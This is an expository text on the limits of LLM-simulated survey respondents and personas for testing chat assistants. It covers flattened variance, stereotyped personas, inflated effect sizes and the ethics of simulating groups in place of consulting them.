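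Using a different model changed the results without making them much more accurate. Pew Research Center simulated its January survey with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives average errors of 13.3 and 11.4 points respectively. The two models were most accurate on almost entirely different questions. GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", and Opus the middle, such as "somewhat". Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65 per cent strongly approved of him, compared with 88 per cent of their GPT twins and 46 per cent of their Opus twins. A developer who had run only one of these simulations would have had no sign that the other would produce such different answers.

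### How much variety survives

The abortion question in the same survey shows how a simulated average can be nearly perfect while the answers bunch together.

| Abortion should be | Real adults | Opus twins | GPT twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% | 32% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |

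If we number the answers from 1 for "legal in all cases" to 4 for "illegal in all cases", the average is almost the same for real adults (2.27) and the Opus twins (2.24). But 34 per cent of the adults hold one of the two absolute positions, compared with only 13 per cent of the twins.

The standard deviation measures this spread, as the typical distance of answers from their average. It is 0.94 for the adults and 0.67 for the Opus twins. Dividing the second by the first gives a measure of flattening, which is the loss of variety among simulated people:

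flattening ratio = simulated standard deviation / human standard deviation = 0.67 / 0.94 ≈ 0.71

A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from each other as much as real people do, and a ratio of 0 means they all give the same answer. The GPT twins have a ratio of 0.85, but their average is further off, at 2.41. The ratio measures only the amount of spread, so a simulator could score 1 even if it put the wrong people at each end of the scale.

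In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as if it were American survey respondents. Its average ratings were close to the human ones, but its individual ratings varied less than people's did. A newer model, GPT-5.4, has since done worse on a different population. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave it the profiles of 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Each profile contained 14 facts, such as age, religion, ethnicity and occupation, and the model answered 30 times for each person.

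The survey had 27 questions about immigration and about whether various acts are ever justifiable. The simulated means differed from the human means by about 0.4 human standard deviations on average, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. The simulated standard deviations averaged only 24 per cent of the human ones, and 23 per cent when one prompt contained the whole questionnaire instead of a few questions.

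On eight questions, the simulated answers did not vary. For example, every simulated person chose 1 when asked how far theft can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The real average was 1.33, so most but not all Singaporeans also chose 1. These eight questions lower the overall figure, and the average ratio for the other 19 is about 34 per cent.

The clearest exception was the question about homosexuality, where the spread of simulated answers was 70 per cent of the spread of human answers. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 reproduced the disagreement because homosexuality is the one moral question on which Singaporeans are known to be divided. If that is right, a simulator will show variety mainly on questions where the developer already expects it.

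Flattening varies between models, so a result from one model in one country can't give a general figure. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the spread of opinion among Americans of the same party. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. The ratio of simulated to real spread was between 0.83 and 0.91 for Qwen3.8-27B in three surveys, and between 0.56 and 0.63 for Gemma-4-26B. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the least variety, with a ratio of 0.41 in the one survey where they tested it. It had to answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have contributed, although that made little difference in Singapore.

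### Why simulated answers bunch together

Part of the explanation lies in how little a persona prompt says. Let X be a person's profile and Y the person's answer to some question. The variance of Y, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

People's answers vary partly because the average answer differs between profiles, and partly because people with the same profile disagree. Two 58-year-old school caretakers in Leeds might have the same schooling and religion and still want very different things from a chatbot. A simulator that gives each person the average answer for their profile keeps the differences between profiles but loses the disagreement within each one.

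If the profile explains a share R² of the variance in real answers, a simulator that gives everyone the typical answer for their profile has a flattening ratio of √R². When a profile explains 6 per cent of the variance, the ratio is about 0.24, so giving typical answers is enough to lose about three-quarters of the spread. The Singapore average is also about 0.24, but this may be a coincidence, because GPT-5.4's answers were wrong in other ways too.

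Adding relevant facts to the profile should therefore help, since each one moves some of the disagreement from the second part to the first. But this is not enough by itself, as Pew's twins had far longer profiles than the Singaporean ones and still avoided many answers altogether. Bang and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on party identification, which explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones.

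The training that turns a language model into an assistant may also contribute to the missing variety. An assistant trained not to approve of theft may be reluctant to express approval even when it plays someone who does approve. This would fit the Singapore results, where seven of the eight questions whose answers did not vary concerned acts such as theft, bribery and terrorism. But Lam and colleagues tested only one finished model. Separating the effect of this training from other causes would require comparing the same model before and after it.

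The form of the question also affects how realistic the spread of answers is. The Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs researchers found that models gave unrealistic distributions of ratings when asked directly for a number. The distributions were much more realistic when the model replied in a sentence and the researchers worked out the rating by comparing that sentence with a set of reference statements. Some of the missing variety in other studies may therefore come from asking for a single digit. This should be less of a problem in tests of chat assistants, because simulated users usually write sentences anyway.

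Raising the sampling temperature is an obvious but limited remedy, because it does little for the answers that simulated people almost never give. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a simulated person has a 2 per cent chance of choosing an unusual answer at a temperature of 1, the chance rises to about 7 per cent at 1.5. A chance of 1 in 10,000 rises only to about 1 in 500.

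The more serious problem is where the added variety comes from. Temperature makes each simulated person less predictable, but it doesn't make one person steadily different from another. Retesting reveals the difference. If V_b is the variance between people's usual answers and V_w is the variance in each person's own answers from one occasion to the next, then:

reliability = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

Suppose real answers have a variance of 1, with V_b = 0.8 and V_w = 0.2, so their reliability is 0.8. A simulator with V_b = 0.2 and V_w = 0.05 has the same reliability, but its total variance is only 0.25, which gives a flattening ratio of 0.5. If the developer raises the temperature until V_w reaches 0.8 and V_b stays the same, the total variance rises to 1 and the usual measure no longer shows any flattening. But reliability falls to 0.2, because most of the variance is now noise.

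To make simulated people more varied, Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, invented life stories, and instructions reminding the model that real people hold mixed views. With Qwen, the resulting people were between 33 and 59 per cent as reliable as humans who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. A test of a chat assistant needs simulated users who stay consistent for a whole conversation. If a user resents correction in one message and welcomes it in the next, the developer can't learn how the assistant treats people who resent correction.

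Their own remedy gives each simulated person lasting individual traits. The prompt specifies how closely the person follows politics, which values matter most to them, and on which issues they disagree with their party. The researchers draw these traits at random from a fixed distribution, then adjust the simulated answers to match each party's totals among other respondents to the same survey. With Qwen, in one of the surveys, this brought reliability to 95 per cent of the human level. The error in the correlations between answers was still about 1.5 times the difference between two samples of real people, and the gains with GPT-6.1 Sol were only partial. The method also requires someone to decide in advance how people differ. That is easier for American politics, where researchers have studied these differences for sixty years, than for what people want from a chatbot.

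### Who disappears from a narrow sample

A simulation that understates how much people vary can still match the average while losing the people at the extremes. Suppose that how strongly users resent being corrected follows a bell curve. About 2.3 per cent of people will be more than two standard deviations above the average, or about 23 in a random sample of 1,000 real people. A test of sycophancy needs these users because they are the most likely to give an honest assistant a bad rating.

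If the simulated people have the right average but a flattening ratio of k, a point two standard deviations above the average among real people is 2/k standard deviations above it among simulated people. With k = 0.6, that is 3.33 standard deviations, and only about 0.04 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond it.

| Flattening ratio | Where a ratio like this occurred | Expected number beyond the point, per 1,000 |
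|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real people | 23 |
| 0.91 | Qwen3.8-27B, within parties, in its most varied survey | 14 |
| 0.6 | Gemma-4-26B, within parties, roughly | 0.4 |
| 0.41 | GPT-6.1 Sol, within parties | 0.0005 |
| 0.24 | GPT-5.4 in Singapore, on average | None |

Opinions on a scale with a few fixed answers don't follow a bell curve, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, a modest loss of spread can remove nearly everyone at the extremes. With a ratio of 0.6, the developer would need about 53,000 simulated people to get the 23 at the extreme that she would find among 1,000 real people. With a ratio of 0.24, no practical number of simulated people would be enough.

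An error in the average can make this better or worse. If the ratio is 0.6 and the simulated average is too high by 0.4 human standard deviations, the typical size of the error in Singapore, the expected number beyond the point rises from 0.4 to about 4 per 1,000. If the average is too low by the same amount, the number falls to 0.03 per 1,000.

A developer can get around this by deliberately including extreme people in her prompts. She can put "You hate being corrected" in 23 of her 1,000 prompts, and she should do so for a known danger. But she chose the number 23 herself, so the test can't measure how common such users are, and she will still miss any extreme trait she didn't think of.

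Flattening does a different kind of harm when simulated people serve as the reference. Recall the 60 per cent of raters who like direct answers and the 40 per cent who like careful caveats, a split that a reward model represents as a gap of about 0.4 points. Suppose the simulated raters bunch together as Pew's twins did on Chinese trade, and 98 per cent choose the direct answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap that fits them is:

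ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9 points

The developer would conclude that her reward model greatly underrates directness. If she retrained it on the simulated choices, the gap between the two answers' scores would become nearly ten times too large. The model would still rank the answers correctly, so a test that only checks the ranking would not detect the error. But the larger gap would push an assistant harder towards directness during training, to the detriment of the 40 per cent who prefer the less direct answer.

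### Effects that look too large

Flattening also makes differences look more important than they are. Researchers often report an effect as a standardised difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Dividing the difference between averages by the standard deviation allows comparison between scales of different lengths. But a simulator can get both averages exactly right and still overstate the effect, because its standard deviation is too small. Suppose that real users rate a new assistant 0.2 standard deviations above the old one. With a flattening ratio of 0.6, the simulated d is 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. With a ratio of 0.24, it is 0.83, which is a large effect by a common rule of thumb, although the real effect is small.

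The missing variety also inflates statistical significance. With 100 people in each group, the usual test statistic is d × √50, and a value above about 2 counts as significant. The real ratings would give a non-significant 1.4, while the simulated ones would give 2.4 with a ratio of 0.6 and 5.9 with a ratio of 0.24.

This may help explain why the simulations by Cui and colleagues produced so many effects where people had shown none. Suppose the true difference is zero, but the simulator favours the new assistant by a tenth of a human standard deviation. With 100 real people per group, a difference that small would give a test statistic of 0.7 and would usually be put down to chance. With the same number of simulated people and a ratio of 0.24, it would give 2.9 and be mistaken for a real effect. Other causes are possible, such as a simulator that recognises what the experiment is about and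 gives the expected responses.

A developer who uses the simulation to plan a human study will recruit too few people. She needs about 392 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The required number is proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference in standard deviations, so she would recruit only 141 per group if the simulated standard deviation is 0.6 times the human one, and 23 if it is 0.24 times. Her chance of detecting the difference would then be about 39 per cent or 10 per cent, respectively. She would probably find nothing and drop an assistant that users do prefer, even though the simulated improvement was the right size on the original scale.

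She can avoid this mistake by comparing effects in raw units, such as points on the rating scale, and taking the standard deviation from earlier human ratings. Those ratings don't have to be of the new assistant, so many developers will already have some. This corrects the standard deviation but not any error in the averages.

### People who do not exist

A simulator that pairs a liking for bluntness with resentment of correction, as in the earlier example, can match the average and spread of human answers to every question and still produce people unlike anyone real. Checking correlations catches some of these errors. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of simulated cultural tastes, Ma and colleagues compared the correlations between answers to different questions in the simulated and human samples. But each correlation covers only two questions, so this check can miss unrealistic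 combinations of three or more answers.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole people. They treat each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions, and define the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers. For every human, they find the nearest simulated person. They then take the 95th percentile of those distances, which is the distance that only the worst-matched 5 per cent of humans exceed, and divide it by the same figure for the distances between humans:

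respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human to nearest simulated person) / d₉₅(human to nearest other human)

If the worst-matched humans are 0.20 away from another human and 0.25 away from a simulated person, the gap is the ratio of the two distances, 1.25. A second sample of real people should have a gap of 1, and Kumagae and Kaneko found that it did, to within 0.001.

Six language models simulated respondents to two American surveys, one about values and one about politics. All six scored worse than a crude procedure called Marginals, which builds each fake respondent by drawing every answer separately from the real distribution for that question. These respondents can therefore combine conflicting answers, such as devoutness with atheism, or socialism with a wish to abolish taxes. A Gaussian copula, which also keeps the correlations between pairs of questions, scored better than Marginals.

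| | Values survey | Political survey |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Marginals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models after correction of each question | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

The comparison was uneven because the statistical methods used answers from the people they had to match, while the language models had only demographic facts. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore present the statistical methods as reference points, not competitors. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, made after they adjusted the simulated answers to match the human distribution on each question. The language models then did slightly better than Marginals, but all of them still did worse than the copula. So even when the right number of simulated people gave each answer, individuals still had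 the wrong combinations of answers.

The same gap can come from too little variety or too little realism, and developers who look only at the gap can't tell which they need to fix. The researchers therefore also measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest human. On the values survey, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.72, where a second human sample would score about 1. Its simulated people were unusually close to some human because they clustered around common types, leaving unusual humans unmatched. On the political survey, Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21, so many of its simulated people were further from any human than humans are from each other.

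The usual remedies didn't close the gap. Temperatures between 0.1 and 1.5 changed each model's gap by at most 0.033, though higher temperatures produced more simulated people unlike any human. Larger models and more reasoning usually helped a little, and so did showing the model all of a person's earlier answers instead of up to three. No setting did better than the copula. Simulating more people also helped, but slowly. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that three of the models would need between 500,000 and 700,000 simulated people to match a group of 100 humans as closely as another 100 humans would.

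Simulated opinions may be too strongly related to each other on some subjects and too weakly on others. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated Americans as among real ones. Lam and colleagues found that simulated Singaporean opinions on immigration were too weakly related to each other. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction without knowing whether her own simulator makes these relationships too strong or too weak.

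If a simulator makes the correlations between preferences too strong, tests on simulated people can overstate how well a personalised assistant works. Suppose an assistant learns from a user's questions about money that she likes blunt answers, and guesses from this how she wants advice about her health. If the two preferences have a correlation of 0.2 among real people, one explains only 4 per cent of the variation in the other, and the guess will often be wrong. If the simulated correlation is 1.6 times as strong, one preference explains about 10 per cent of the variation in the other, and if it is 4.6 times as strong, about 85 per cent. The assistant would then pass a test on simulated people but give blunt news about their health to many real people who wanted it broken gently.

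## Caricature and stereotyped personas

A persona prompt usually describes someone's social groups before anything more personal. Marta's prompt, for example, gives her age, job and schooling before her belief about antibiotics. The simulator can give those group facts too much or too little weight, or the wrong meaning.

### What counts as a caricature

Suppose real people rate how technical they like an assistant's answers to be, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who left school at sixteen average 5, and an equal number of other people average 6. Within each group, the standard deviation is 2. Here is how three kinds of error would change those figures:

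| | Early leavers | Everyone else | Spread within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Average error | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Flattening | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Caricature | 4 | 7 | 2 |

An average error shifts everyone by the same amount, flattening makes the members of a group too similar, and caricature exaggerates a real difference between groups. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends checking the mean and variance of simulated behaviour separately, which would catch the first two errors. If the developer ran that check on the whole population, the caricatured simulation would have the correct mean of 5.5 and somewhat too much variance, but the check would not show that the differences between groups were the cause.

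Misportrayal happens when simulated members of a group sound more like outsiders' ideas of them than like the members' own accounts. An outsider's idea may be a caricature, or it may be a false stereotype that invents a difference or gets its direction wrong.

### Exaggeration in free text

Caricature is harder to measure in messages than in ratings. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a method that needs no human data. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments on a range of topics as 15 kinds of people. When the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote mostly about identity if it was playing a non-binary person, but wrote about the topic if it was playing simply "a person".

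The method compares three sets of 100 texts: the persona on the topic, an unspecified person on the topic, and the persona with no topic. It first measures individuation, which is how easily a classifier can distinguish the first set from the second. The classifier is trained on 80 per cent of the texts in these two sets and tested on the rest. If its accuracy is only 50 per cent, which is no better than chance, the persona's texts are not distinct enough to be tested for caricature.

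The next measurement is exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues find the words that distinguish the texts with a persona and no topic from those with a topic and no persona. They use these words to draw a line between "all topic" and "all persona" in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. If s is a set of texts' average similarity to the persona end of that line, then:

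exaggeration = (s of persona on topic − s of unspecified person on topic) / (s of persona with no topic − s of unspecified person on topic)

If the three similarities are −0.1 for the persona on the topic, −0.2 for the unspecified person and 0.3 for the persona with no topic, the score is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A score of 0 means the persona made no difference along this line, and a score of 1 means the text is as much about the persona as it would be with no topic.

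The classifier distinguished every persona from the unspecified person better than chance. Exaggeration in the forum comments was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. It was also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones. This helps the developer slightly, because Marta is writing about a cold and some leftover tablets, which leaves less room for generalities about caretakers.

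Because the method uses no human data, it can't distinguish a caricature from a real difference between groups. It also misses stereotypes that don't dominate the text. For example, the simulated women had low caricature scores, although the text GPT-4 generated for them described how pleased they were with a new vacuum cleaner.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a similar pattern across several models. Self-descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less in meaning and contained more words that marked the persona's group. Up to 10.5 per cent of the texts by Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other groups. Yet on survey questions, simulated opinions were closest to real ones for Black personas and furthest for White personas. A developer therefore has to check the writing style of simulated people separately from their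 opinions.

### Members' accounts and outsiders' guesses

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether language models misportray identity groups. They recruited 3,200 Americans to cover 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imagined how a member would answer. Four language models, including GPT-4, answered the same open questions 100 times from the perspective of each identity. Wang and colleagues used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'.

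Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per group for the question of what it is like to belong to the group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per group, and the corresponding counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. These counts exaggerate the amount of independent evidence because all six measures used the same answers. Still, the result for non-binary people and people with impaired vision held for both kinds of question.

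When told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns what to associate with "a blind person" from text that uses those words, much of it written by people who can see. The results for simulated White people may have a different cause, because White people seldom mention their own race and it is other people who mention it.

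The models did not misportray groups when asked to judge whether a message was offensive or to rewrite it more positively. This matters for the reference role because choosing the better of two answers is more like judging a message than writing about one's life. But identity made little difference to either the human or the simulated answers in these tasks, so the result doesn't show that personas can represent people's distinctive preferences.

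Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to Black participants' own accounts, though not all the way. It helped less for White men and women.
- **Higher temperature.** GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4. Even then, it matched human variety only on a measure that counts unusual words and word pairs.
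- **Personas without demographics.** When the aim was only to get a wide range of responses, personas with random hobbies and habits did best with three of the four models. No model needed race, gender, age or disability to reach its widest range.

The last remedy is the most useful for red-teaming. A developer who only wants varied messages to test a reward model can describe what people believe and how they write, and leave out their demographic group. She still needs the group if she wants to know whether the model treats some groups worse than others.

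The four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text. Later studies found that newer models still get group differences wrong, but these studies compared simulated answers with surveys and not with outsiders' guesses, so they don't show whether misportrayal has lessened.

### People who do not fit their group

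Many real people hold a view that is unusual for their group. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), Liu, Diab and Fried found that 44.5 per cent of American liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Liu and colleagues call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending.

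Liu and colleagues gave seven models a group and an opinion, and had them write statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion. The average success rates were:

| Subject of the opinion | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

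The average drop was 9.7 percentage points, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright. When a political opinion was unusual for the group, about a quarter of the statements did not support it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models generalised from the group and overrode the rest of the prompt.

GPT-3.5, the most capable model tested, had almost no trouble expressing unusual opinions on race and gender. But its success rate fell from 100 to 83.5 per cent when the unusual opinions were political, and its statements were much less varied than the other models'. Newer models may follow such prompts better, but the test covered only personas with two traits, and only single statements rather than whole conversations.

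Giving a simulated person an unusual opinion reduced caricature. The average exaggeration score, measured as in CoMPosT, fell from 0.146 to 0.114. Developers should therefore include simulated people who don't fit their group, and check that the simulator has followed the prompt.

### How much a group should explain

When human answers are available, the developer can measure how strongly group membership predicts them and compare this with the simulation. The usual measure is the share of the variance that lies between groups, known as eta-squared:

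η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Suppose real answers have a total variance of 100, of which 5 lies between groups and 95 within them. Group membership then explains 5 per cent. If the simulator doubles the gaps between groups, the variance between them becomes 4 times as large, because variance uses squared distances. If it also halves the spread within groups, the variance within them falls to a quarter:

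η² = 20 / (20 + 23.75) ≈ 0.46

Caricature and flattening might each look moderate, but together they raise the share from 5 to about 46 per cent. Either one alone would raise it to about 17 per cent, so the developer can't tell from the share which one she has. She also needs to compare the raw gaps between groups.

The two distortions can also hide each other. If the spread within groups halved and the gaps between groups became 3.9 times as large, the total variance would still be 100. The flattening ratio would be a perfect 1, even though group membership would explain 76 per cent of the variance in answers.

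*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real answers to an American social survey and the World Values Survey with answers simulated by two Claude and two Llama models. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variance in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent in the simulation. At 67 per cent, the simulated gaps between political groups were nearly 12 times too large relative to the spread within groups. Political views were more strongly related to real attitudes to gender roles, explaining about 10 per cent of the variance, but the simulated share was still much higher, at 60 to 69 per cent.

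These are extreme cases. For most combinations of model and prompt, the median increase was between 3 and 14 percentage points. It was positive for every combination, and more capable models did no better. When the models gave probabilities for each answer to the American survey, the median increase was 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Chen and colleagues also examined what would happen if a company used the simulation to decide which group to target. With Sonnet giving single answers, the typical gap between groups in the American survey was 2.3 times the real one, and the wrong group came out as the most extreme in 50 per cent of cases. In the international survey, the typical gap was 2.5 times the real one, and the wrong group came out as the most extreme in 72 per cent of cases. In 28 per cent of the international cases, the simulated gap was at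 least 25 percentage points while the real gap was at most 10.

Some of this exaggeration may come from the prompt, which told the model to predict how one specific person would answer. If 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another favour something, the best guess is "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second. A perfectly informed simulator could then turn a gap of 10 points into one of 100. But Sonnet's median increase was about as large when it gave probabilities, which suggests that the wording of the prompt isn't the whole explanation.

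### Differences that shrink or reverse

Simulators don't always exaggerate real differences. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, compared adults under 35 with those aged 65 or over in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The younger group was lonelier in every country, by between 0.89 and 1.30 points on a scale from 3 to 9, although a common stereotype is that loneliness mainly affects old people.

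Mistral Small 4 simulated older people as lonelier than younger people in France, Italy and Poland, by 0.93 to 1.37 points. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same in Italy and Poland. In France and Sweden it correctly simulated younger people as lonelier, but by only 0.23 and 0.47 points, compared with real gaps of 1.00 and 1.30. Both models were fairly accurate about younger people, and most of the error came from overstating older people's loneliness.

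DeepSeek V4 Flash made a different mistake. In France, its averages for both age groups were about 0.7 points too low, so the gap between them, 0.93, was nearly right. This ordinary error in the averages would matter if the developer wanted to know how many lonely people would use her assistant.

Li and colleagues also had the models estimate the distribution of each age group's scores directly, without role-playing. For France, Terra estimated a gap of 0.95 points between the age groups, which was almost exactly right, although the gap among its simulated people was only 0.23. Mistral's direct estimates of the gap were also more accurate than its simulations in every country, but DeepSeek's were usually less accurate.

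Other evidence suggests differences between personas sometimes disappear. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested a method that draws several viewpoints from the model and then uses them to answer as a particular person. For half of the survey questions, the model generated the same opinion in every viewpoint, whatever the person's demographics.

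Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* whether groups that disagree strongly in real life also disagree strongly in simulation. If they do, real and simulated disagreement should have a strong positive correlation. The correlation was weak or negative for political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, and GPT-4o's correlation for websites was −0.37. They conclude that simulated groups tend to converge, but a weak correlation could also mean that a simulator exaggerates some disagreements and misses others.

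They also found that longer descriptions can make personas more alike. When they added education, decision style and background to age and gender, the average distance between personas in one model's internal representations fell from 14.38 to 5.90. In a marketing test, personas with only an age and gender were 61.8 per cent accurate, compared with 50.7 per cent for customer profiles written by experts. This seems to conflict with Kumagae and Kaneko's finding that showing a model more of a person's earlier answers usually helps a little. The results may differ because those answers came from the person being simulated, while a customer profile describes a type.

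The results may be mixed because simulators rely on stereotypes where familiar ones exist and otherwise give everyone much the same answer. There are many stereotypes about politics and old age, but few about taste in websites. If so, a developer can't assume that her simulator will exaggerate group differences in what people want from a chatbot. It might produce a false difference between graduates and people who left school early in how technical they like answers to be, and miss a real one in how much they mind being corrected.

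### False bias and hidden failure

A caricature can make a fair reward model look biased. Suppose that the model wrongly scores agreement higher for 10 per cent of the messages that mention a false belief tentatively, and for 40 per cent of those that insist on it. Among real users, 20 per cent insist, whether or not they left school early. The error rate is therefore the same for both groups:

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

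Now suppose that the simulator makes early leavers stubborn, so that 80 per cent of them insist, but gets everyone else right. The error rate for early leavers rises to:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The developer would report that the reward model flatters early leavers about twice as often as other people. Each error she found would be real, since the beliefs are false whoever holds them, but the difference between the groups would come entirely from the simulator. If she then trained the model to contradict early leavers more, she would introduce a bias.

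She can avoid this by keeping the message the same and changing only the sentence about schooling. If the scores change, the reward model is reacting to the schooling. This test won't detect a problem that depends on how people who left school early actually write. She needs real messages to find that kind of problem.

Caricatured simulations can also hide a reward model's failures. Suppose the model always favours simple answers for people who mention leaving school at sixteen. If 60 per cent of real early leavers want simple answers and 40 per cent want technical detail, the model fails 40 per cent of them. But if 95 per cent of the simulated early leavers want simple answers, the measured failure rate is only 5 per cent. The measured rate is too low because the simulation leaves out most of the people who don't fit the stereotype, and those are the people the model serves badly.

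Suppose she knows the real split and writes 400 of 1,000 prompts for early leavers who want technical detail. If the simulator falls back on the stereotype as often as the models did with unusual political opinions, it will fail to follow the prompt in about 96 of those 400 cases, and the measured failure rate will be about 30 per cent instead of 40. She can fix much of this by having another model check each message against its prompt and replacing those that don't match. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements of such matches agreed closely with those of human raters.

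### Simulation in place of participation

Even an accurate simulation may be objectionable if it means nobody asks the people concerned. Hullman and colleagues cite proposals to use language models to study small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups. Developers are also least likely to have human answers from these groups to check the simulation against.

Wang and colleagues connect this with a long history of other people speaking for marginalised groups. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people to study blindness, although a blindfolded person doesn't get around the way a blind person does. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma. A simulator that repeats outsiders' views could reinforce such mistakes while giving the impression that the group had been consulted. Wang and colleagues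 add that better models wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still decide whom to leave out.

Defenders of simulation usually reply that harmful tests can hurt the people who take part. A developer testing whether an assistant encourages self-harm or repeats abuse aimed at a minority would have to expose vulnerable people to the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. In a small community, the same few people might have to take part repeatedly. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified when it supplements human studies, or when participation would distress people or be too expensive.

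That reply is strong for tests that could hurt someone, but it doesn't apply to most questions about preferences. Asking blind people how much detail they want in a photo description harms nobody. At $12 an hour, the rate Wang and colleagues paid, half an hour with each of 100 people would cost $600 before recruitment fees.

When a test could harm human participants, simulated users can take part in the conversations while members of the group being simulated help decide what counts as harm, correct the persona prompts and review selected results, with warnings and the freedom to stop. This would still expose some people to unpleasant material, and a few reviewers can't represent everyone in their group. But the reviewers could tell the developer that a persona is wrong before she uses its answers to judge what the group wants.

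## Simulated users compared with the people they copy

A digital twin, unlike Marta, copies a real person, so researchers can ask both the same question, or have both talk to the same chatbot, and compare the results.

### High accuracy, low correlation

Park and colleagues made the best-known twins. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. It then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each person. The twins' score of 85 per cent is the share of answers they got right divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues adjusted the score this way because people don't always give the same answer twice.

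*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* compares twins with real people on a large scale, and its results look much worse, with an average correlation of 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, adds that the twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, the same kind of flattening as in Pew's twins.

An invented example shows how the same answers can produce both figures. Suppose 100 people and their twins answer a yes-or-no question:

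| | Twin answers yes | Twin answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers yes | 60 | 10 |
| Person answers no | 20 | 10 |

The twins match 70 of the 100 people. If 82 people would repeat their own answer two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 70 / 82, or about 85 per cent. The correlation is:

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 0.22

In the top line, the twin and the person it copies both answer yes in 60 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 56 per cent that chance would produce given how often each side answers yes. A simulator that answered yes for everyone, using no information about them, would also match 70 people and score 85 per cent.

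The twins' correlation with the people they copy is still low after normalising for how consistently people repeat their own answers. If 70 of 100 people answer yes on each occasion and 82 give the same answer both times, the correlation between their two sets of answers is about 0.57. The twins' correlation of 0.22 is only 38 per cent of that.

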